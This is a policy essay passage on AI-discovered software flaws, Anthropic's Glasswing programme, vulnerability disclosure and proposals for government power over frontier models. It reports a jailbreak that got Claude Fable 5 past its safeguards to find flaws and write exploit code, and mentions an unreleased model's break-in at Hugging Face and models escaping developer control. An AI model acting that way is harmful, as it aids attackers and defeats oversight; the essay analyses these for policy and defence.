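Checking reports also takes work, and Anthropic has left much of it to maintainers. By November it had sent them 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review, in some cases at their request. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that tracks software flaws, criticised a newer Anthropic scanning tool for adding to this burden. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

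By November the outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had passed on 1,862 of these to maintainers, so up to 4,147 were confirmed but unreported. Some of those are duplicates, or bugs that maintainers wouldn't bother to fix. The rest are zero-days that Anthropic holds because it can't report them fast enough. Its intention differs from a spy agency's, but a thief who copied its list would get much the same thing as one who copied the agency's.

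### Doubts about the data

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the Harvard study of duplicate bug reports, called Project Glasswing a fantastic public relations move. He thought there was "something fishy" about the figures and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

At launch, Anthropic claimed thousands of serious flaws, but its published research mentioned only one with a public identifier, according to VulnCheck. In June, the Atlantic Council, a think tank, found that the company had revealed the details of 27 of the 1,611 entries in its public ledger. The council argued that Anthropic could have published totals by type of flaw or kind of project without helping attackers.

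The ledger lists a "hash" of each finding, a short code computed from the finding's full description. Nobody can work back from the code to the flaw, but changing one word of the description would produce a different code. When Anthropic publishes the description, outsiders can check that it matches the code. A match proves that the company had written down the finding by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

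The ledger and the dashboard also give different counts of fixed flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher found 202 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger when the dashboard showed 421. By November the ledger showed 217 and the dashboard 629, which implies 15 new fixes in two months by the ledger's count and 208 by the dashboard's. Anthropic's published definitions don't account for the difference. The ledger may lag behind because the company has updated it in occasional batches.

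The Infosecurity Magazine headline *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) is based on a count of 217 fixed flaws. This understates Glasswing's total because the ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects. Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 flaws in one version of Firefox.

Garrity also questioned how over 90% of the findings could be genuine when so many turned out to be duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as true positives. The figure therefore measures how often the model describes a real flaw, which is a lower standard than finding a new one that needs repair. Severity is a bigger problem, because among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers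 gave 51.3% those ratings.

### The race after disclosure

Himanshu Anand, an analyst, tested how fast an attacker could now turn a patch into an exploit. He downloaded the changes in a set of security patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, and used a language model to build a working exploit in 30 minutes. The Decoder reports that this used to take experienced people days.

Anand is an expert and React's code is public, so half an hour is closer to the best case than the average. Anthropic's security team took longer with harder targets. According to the Atlantic Council, Mythos turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the core of Windows into exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

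Faster exploits matter most to people who used to update before attackers had a working exploit. Suppose attackers once needed a week to turn a patch into an exploit and now need half an hour. Someone who takes 43 days to update used to be exposed for 36 days and is now exposed for almost 43, about a fifth longer. Someone who updates within a week used to avoid exposure and can now be exposed for up to seven days.

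Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures and attacks up to August. Help Net Security reports that public disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers were seen using (0.23%, or one in 431) will probably rise as they exploit more of the newest ones. This share also doesn't measure how quickly attacks follow disclosure. Aspen Digital cites a dashboard showing an average gap of under a day between disclosure and first attack, but that average covers only the few flaws that attackers use.

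Attackers used an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from Google's totals for all exploited flaws leaves fewer than 3 n-days (flaws that were already public) a month in 2025 and between 6 and 7 in 2026. The number of exploited n-days therefore more than doubled, which fits the analysts' suspicion that AI is helping attackers.

The flaws AI finds also seem to be more dangerous. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. The analysts attribute the difference largely to researchers aiming their AI tools at sensitive systems.

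### Gold Eagle

The US government is responding to the surge in reports with the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which President Trump ordered on 2 June and the administration announced on 14 July. The clearinghouse's software for screening submissions launched in August (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

Gold Eagle checks flaws that AI finds, removes duplicate reports, and then tells the software's maker through VINCE, a system that Carnegie Mellon University built for coordinated disclosure. Reports that don't involve AI still go to VINCE directly, according to Mondaq. The government also wants to coordinate scanning so that several companies don't waste effort on the same code.

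If this works, maintainers will get one report when they might otherwise have had eleven. It would do less to ease the shortage of people to write patches. Aspen Digital complained that the government had not explained how it would validate patches, which industries it would help first, or what it would do for organisations too poor to act on a warning. It also noted that several private projects already scan and patch open-source code, mostly without government involvement and without giving maintainers a say in how they are run.

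Companies also have legal worries. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Mondaq advised participants to check whether it covered them.

CISA, one of the agencies that run Gold Eagle, expects to leave most flaws alone. Jay Gazlay, who oversees its vulnerability work, said in October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting them as they arrive. According to MeriTalk, he also said that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored" and told agencies to focus on internet-facing systems and flaws that attackers are known to use. Google's figures support his view. But waiting for evidence of attacks gives up part of the head start from early warning, and some flaws become urgent only after an attacker combines them with others.

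### Useful time, or a longer queue

The argument that Glasswing gave defenders useful time rests mainly on its partners' repairs. Before Mythos or anything like it was on general sale, Mozilla, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks repaired products that huge numbers of people use. Giving the model to software makers first also makes sense because a maker's fix protects every customer, while a hospital that found a flaw in its operating system could only report it and wait.

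How much time defenders gained depends on what others could already do. Aspen Digital describes how the researcher Niels Provos built better software around older, publicly available Claude models and reproduced some of Mythos's findings. Aisle, a start-up, claims similar results with open models. Schneier flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at writing exploits.

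The second half of that claim has independent support, since Mythos was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The restriction probably gave defenders little extra time against people looking for ordinary flaws, and more against people who needed a finished exploit. When the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 appeared in June, the security company XBOW said the model would have been the next Mythos if it had come out half a year earlier. That suggests defenders had only a few extra months.

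In 2026, VulnCheck found 442 published flaws whose discovery could be attributed to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. That is 0.45%, about twice the overall rate in Google's data, but two cases are too few to show a difference. Nobody knows how many of the 442 flaws criminals would have found without Anthropic's help.

The opposing reading is that Glasswing moved the work from finding flaws to fixing them and left the fixing to volunteers. The evidence largely supports this for open-source software. The Atlantic Council warned that reporting flaws without supporting the people who maintain the code was likely to fail, and noted that attackers also hijack maintainers' accounts, which code scanning does not prevent. Anthropic and six other organisations had contributed $12.5 million in March to help maintainers cope, which was a start, but the money was spread over an enormous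 number of projects.

AI may reduce some of this work. According to the Times Leader, a Microsoft tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to check each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel. At that price, checking all 37,966 of Anthropic's candidates would cost about $137,000. Curl's experience suggests that maintainers would still have to decide which real bugs matter and to write or approve the patches.

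The choice of partners also raises a competition problem. Swire's follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes secrecy for security from secrecy to beat competitors, and both motives were present here. Partners could strengthen their products while rivals waited, and Anthropic was selling a security tool to large companies while publicising what its private model could find. The Atlantic Council said that developers should not use open-source flaws as leverage to win such contracts. Anthropic at first also limited how widely partners could share their findings. By late May it had allowed them to tell regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

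Aspen Digital concludes that governments should shift their focus from restricting models to helping more defenders use them, with training and people to check the results. That would extend access beyond the defenders Anthropic chooses. It would also produce more vulnerability reports, so it makes sense only if funding for repairs grows at least as fast.

Software was the favourable case by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, because each flaw had a fix and someone who could write it. Even so, almost seven months after the launch, Anthropic knew of patches for about one in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported. If health agencies had a buffer of the same length before a model that helps with biological weapons became widely available, they would have no list of faults to correct, so they would have to do most of their preparation before anyone had built the model.

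## Who decides whether an AI capability is disclosed

Anthropic alone chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview and how soon. When the US government wants to keep a software flaw secret, ten departments and agencies can argue about it under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), and some of them, such as Commerce and the Treasury, have little use for hacking tools. An AI company's sales staff may want to release a model that its security staff want to hold back, but they all work for the same company, and none of them represents the hospitals and banks that attackers might target with the model.

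Governments began to claim a role in these decisions in 2026. On 2 June, the United States set up a voluntary review of models before release, and ten days later it forced Anthropic to withdraw a model already on sale.

### Who learns what

An AI developer has more options for partial disclosure than someone who reports a software flaw. It can reveal that a capability exists, explain how it obtained the capability, or give access to it. It can also choose to tell the government, vetted defenders, rival developers or the public. The table gives the main effect of each combination of disclosure and audience.

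| Recipient | That the capability exists | How the developer obtained it | Access to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government** | Agencies can prepare and warn others | Agencies can judge how soon others will follow | Agencies can test the model, or use it for spying |
| **Vetted defenders** | They know what to protect first | They rarely need this | They can find and repair weaknesses |
| **Rival developers** | They can test their own models for it, or race to match it | They can copy the method | They can try to distil the model |
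| **The public** | People can prepare and debate, and attackers learn what to look for | Anyone with enough computing power can use the method | Anyone can use the capability, including attackers |

In July 2025 OpenAI revealed only that its mathematics capability existed, while DeepSeek had published the method and weights of R1. Anthropic publicly announced Mythos Preview's capability, gave selected defenders access and kept the training method secret.

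These choices affect one another because access makes distillation possible and news of a capability can help rivals match it. A developer can widen a disclosure later but can't take it back, which is a reason to start with the narrowest disclosure that lets somebody act on it.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

In June 2024, researchers who had interviewed 66 experts proposed a system called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities (CDDC), loosely modelled on how people who find software flaws report them. In this proposal, a dual-use capability is one that poses a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help defenders. Examples include designing biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control.

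The proposal illustrates the process with an imaginary AI company that tests a model partway through training and finds it has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The steps are as follows.

1. **The finder reports.** The company sends its evidence to a central coordinator, preferably a government office with legal protection for the people who report to it. Outside evaluators, independent researchers and government testers could also be finders, and they would tell the developer as well.
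2. **The coordinator sorts.** It judges how serious the report is and passes it to the agency that leads on that type of risk. For hacking, that is CISA.
3. **The agency checks.** CISA verifies the company's test results, finds them alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens its security and restricts the model.
4. **Defenders respond.** Agencies and the company use the model to find flaws in several industries and get them fixed. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves very little with it.

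Events in 2026 roughly followed the early part of this story, with Mythos as the model, Glasswing as the defensive programme and Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for the flaws. The happy ending is less certain because it depends on people fixing flaws about as fast as the model finds them, which Glasswing's open-source maintainers could not do.

The proposal's other example is an open-source biological design tool that somebody improves until it gives real help in designing pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, so the coordinator would help governments track progress in the field and develop countermeasures gradually.

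The researchers also suggested that a company might stay quiet because it fears officials will leak its trade secrets. Reporting can carry legal risks too, since someone who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information might break the law by receiving it. In 2024, AI company employees had no specific whistleblower protection, and no government office was responsible for collecting voluntary reports. The researchers therefore wanted Congress to create the coordinator, protect those who report to it and strengthen the duty to report.

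Unlike the VEP, CDDC would leave the company to decide whether to release anything. The coordinator would only pass on information, but officials would learn of the capability early enough to object. The proposal built on reporting rules in a 2023 order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), so the coordinator would now need a new legal basis.

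### What developers must report about internal models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering models that never leave the company. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

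SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that evade their developers' control. It covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a model that makes a human hacker ten times as productive might fall outside it.

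Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. Discovering a dangerous ability is not in itself an incident, because nothing has gone wrong yet. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but this too applies to incidents.

In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will take more than 10^25 operations to train. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards by the time they put it on the market. The EU's AI Act exempts research and development before that point, and its recitals exclude most purely internal use. A company could therefore probably use a model in its own research for months before it had to give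 the AI Office a risk report.

### A voluntary review under secret rules

The US federal review is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

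The order rules out compulsory licensing. An earlier version allowed the government 90 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), but Trump put off signing it because he worried it would slow American companies competing with China. Mondaq suggests companies may feel they have to take part anyway, since refusing could damage their reputation and attract national security scrutiny.

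The review leaves out two important groups of capabilities. The classified test measures hacking, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days also come before a planned release, so a developer that intends to keep a model for its own research has no release date to trigger a review, although it may ask the government to assess the model.

The order also gives the main decision to the director of the NSA, which spies as well as defends. The NSA has a large role in the VEP too, but other departments can outvote it there, whereas the order only requires the director to consult them.

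Agencies finished the detailed framework in August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. These companies did not get a copy of the final text, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House presented it at a meeting where they could not scan or photograph it, so they relied largely on memory. The text contained no procedure for telling the public about incidents that unreleased models cause, such as that summer's break-in at Hugging Face.

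In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), critics warned that the government might be quietly choosing who gets a head start. In September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. The government could reasonably keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on them. It is much harder to see why the deadlines, the rules for choosing partners or any right of appeal should be secret. The government made the same mistake with the VEP, whose charter it published nearly eight years after first writing down the rules.

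### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a few Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. It could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

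According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

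Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model available since 2025. If this is right, attackers could easily replace what they lost when Fable 5 became unavailable, while defenders lost a useful tool. But Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong reason to want it back on sale.

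Officials also had to decide quickly, and they could restore access later if the jailbreak proved minor but couldn't undo any attacks it enabled. Those reasons would justify a short suspension while experts checked the report. They give less support to an 18-day suspension under criteria that nobody outside the government could see.

The government let a group of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to DW, he also wrote that the decision followed commitments by Anthropic, including one to look proactively for security problems.

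By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. As a result of the dispute over this one jailbreak, the company promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for its research, which gave the state a larger role in future releases without any new law.

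*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the directive as an escalation. Export controls regulate who receives a product and in which country. The VEP's question of whether others already have the same ability would have been more useful here. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment". Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

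The company has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could learn it. A comparison with existing tools would probably have settled the Fable dispute, as long as someone other than Anthropic ran it.

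### Proposals for a power to block models

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Members of both parties support some federal control over the most advanced models but disagree about who should exercise it. The table compares three proposals described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

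| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| **American AI Security Act** | The NSA, through recommendations that the developer must generally follow | Before first release, or before redeployment after major changes |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | After a serious incident |
| **Anthropic's draft bill** | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | When a model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |

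The American AI Security Act would make the voluntary review compulsory and extend it to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This would pressure officials to decide, whereas delay under the VEP keeps a flaw secret.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. But as Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill would probably not have covered that incident. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in involved an unreleased model and began in a test. The bill also covers only systems that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Taken literally, that threshold could exempt a new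 model in its first months on sale, when outsiders know least about it.

Anthropic's draft is the most favourable to developers. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only over the danger of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. But the power would cover a model's use as well as its release, so it might apply to models that a company keeps for itself. Outside evaluators would also have to report imminent risks to the department within 72 hours.

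Several of the federal proposals would displace state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, let the federal government block models, and impose a legal duty of care on AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules. If Congress chose the broader override, it could weaken state measures such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

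Two of the three proposals in the table give the leading role to a single agency and the third gives it to a judge, so none would create a counterpart to the VEP's board. The judge would at least hear from both the government and the developer, but the software owners and hospitals at risk would not automatically have a say.

### A secret training method under the VEP's criteria

Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method that raises a model's success rate on simulated network attacks from 10% to 60%. The instructions fill ten pages, and anyone with a good open-weight model could apply them in three months for a few million dollars. (These figures are invented.) The table applies the VEP's main questions to this discovery.

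| VEP question | Answer for the training method | Does the question help? |
|---|---|---|
| **How widely do people use the product?** | No single product is at fault, and the improved model could attack most software | No, because the answer would be the same for any such method |
| **How severe is it, and what does an attacker need?** | Six times as many attacks succeed, but an attacker needs a base model, chips and the method | Yes, and tests can supply figures |
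| **How likely are others to find it?** | Several rivals are working on similar methods and might find it within months | Yes, though only experts can estimate the time |
| **Will the maker fix it, and will users install the fix?** | The method has no patch, so thousands of software makers must repair their own products | Only in part |
| **Can defenders detect an attack?** | They can detect some attacks, but not whether the attacker used this method | Only in part |
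| **What is it worth for intelligence?** | A great deal, because it would help against many targets | Yes, and the answer may tempt officials to keep it |
| **How would disclosure affect relations with industry?** | The holder is itself a company and could lose its lead over rivals | No, because the question assumes that a government holds the secret |
| **How would it affect foreign partners?** | Allies run the same vulnerable software and would want access | Yes |

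The criteria give a fair picture of the danger, but they fail as a guide to whether to disclose it. The VEP assumes that disclosure goes to someone who can remove the flaw, and nobody can remove a training method. If the laboratory followed the VEP's default and published the ten pages, it would give the capability to every group with enough chips. The laboratory could tell the government that the capability exists and share the test results without revealing the method, which need not give the capability to anyone else.

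Suppose vetted defenders need a month to get access to the improved model, and then use it to fix 20% of the remaining serious flaws each month. If the laboratory publishes the method immediately, attackers will have their own version after three months. Defenders will have had two months to work by then, and 64% of the flaws (0.8^2) will still be open.

If the laboratory instead shares access but keeps the method secret, hostile groups might need six months to find the method and three more to apply it. Defenders would have eight months, leaving 0.8^8, or about 17%, of the flaws open. News that the capability exists might help these groups find the method in three months, which would leave defenders five months and about 33% of the flaws open. If the laboratory told nobody, all the flaws would still be open when the attackers were ready.

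The advantage of keeping the method secret depends on fast repairs. Open-source maintainers in Glasswing fixed less than 20% of the flaws a month. At 2% a month, 96% of the flaws would still be open after immediate publication and 85% after eight months of shared access, so secrecy would achieve much less.

In this example, the laboratory should tell the government about the capability straight away and give vetted defenders access to the model through its own servers. Only the staff who need the method should be able to read it. A description of the test would let rivals check whether their own models had made a similar jump, but they don't need to know what caused the jump. The public announcement could wait until the most important repairs were finished or there were signs that someone else had found the method.

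The law would require the laboratory to disclose very little. If it used the method on one of its largest models and assessed the catastrophic risks of using that model internally, it would have to send California a summary of the assessment. The federal government might learn nothing until the laboratory prepared to release a model, and perhaps not even then. In the EU, the AI Office could ask about training methods once a model was on the market. The laboratory could meet all these obligations and still keep the capability from almost everyone who could prepare for it.

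### Objections to reporting

A collection of reports on dangerous capabilities would attract thieves because it would show a foreign agency which company to attack and what to look for. The NSA's loss of its hacking tools is a reason to doubt that a government office can keep the reports safe. If a developer and a coordinator each have a 2% chance of losing the information in a given year, the chance that at least one of them loses it is about 4%.

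The danger depends on what the reports contain. A thief who learns that a model can attack power grids still has to steal or build the model. The coordinator can keep the test results and leave the method and weights with the developer. Officials who need to check a claim can visit the developer or use its servers. A short report still helps a thief choose a target, but the developer will often announce the capability within months.

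Another objection is that the government may want the capability for its own use. This has some force, since the NSA is reportedly using Mythos in offensive operations, and its director decides which models enter the federal review. The order provides for limits on how agencies use a model during those 30 days, but the limits aren't public.

During that time, the NSA could also use the model to find zero-days. Those flaws should go through the VEP, but the VEP has exceptions for some partner agreements, and an agency might argue that the developer's non-disclosure terms qualify for one. A published rule could prevent that argument.

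Sending reports to a civilian coordinator would also help, because defenders would learn of a capability at the same time as intelligence agencies. An agency could still ask for access. But agencies can already buy access or make private agreements with developers, so a company that doesn't report a capability mostly keeps that information from the departments that defend against attacks.

A duty to report can also discourage companies from testing, because a developer that never tests a model's ability to design pathogens has nothing to report about it. California's rule has this weakness, since it calls for a summary of "any" assessment. But the law also requires developers to publish how they assess internal risks, so a company that skipped the tests it had described would be breaking a public promise, though outsiders might find that hard to prove.

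Legislators can reduce the problem by requiring companies to run the tests as well as report the results, and by giving outside evaluators their own duty to report, as Anthropic's draft would. They could also protect companies that report promptly from penalties based on the report. That protection would need limits, or a company could report a danger and then ignore it. If the definitions are vague, companies that fear punishment may report every unusual test result. The CDDC paper warns that a coordinator could then receive too many reports to handle.
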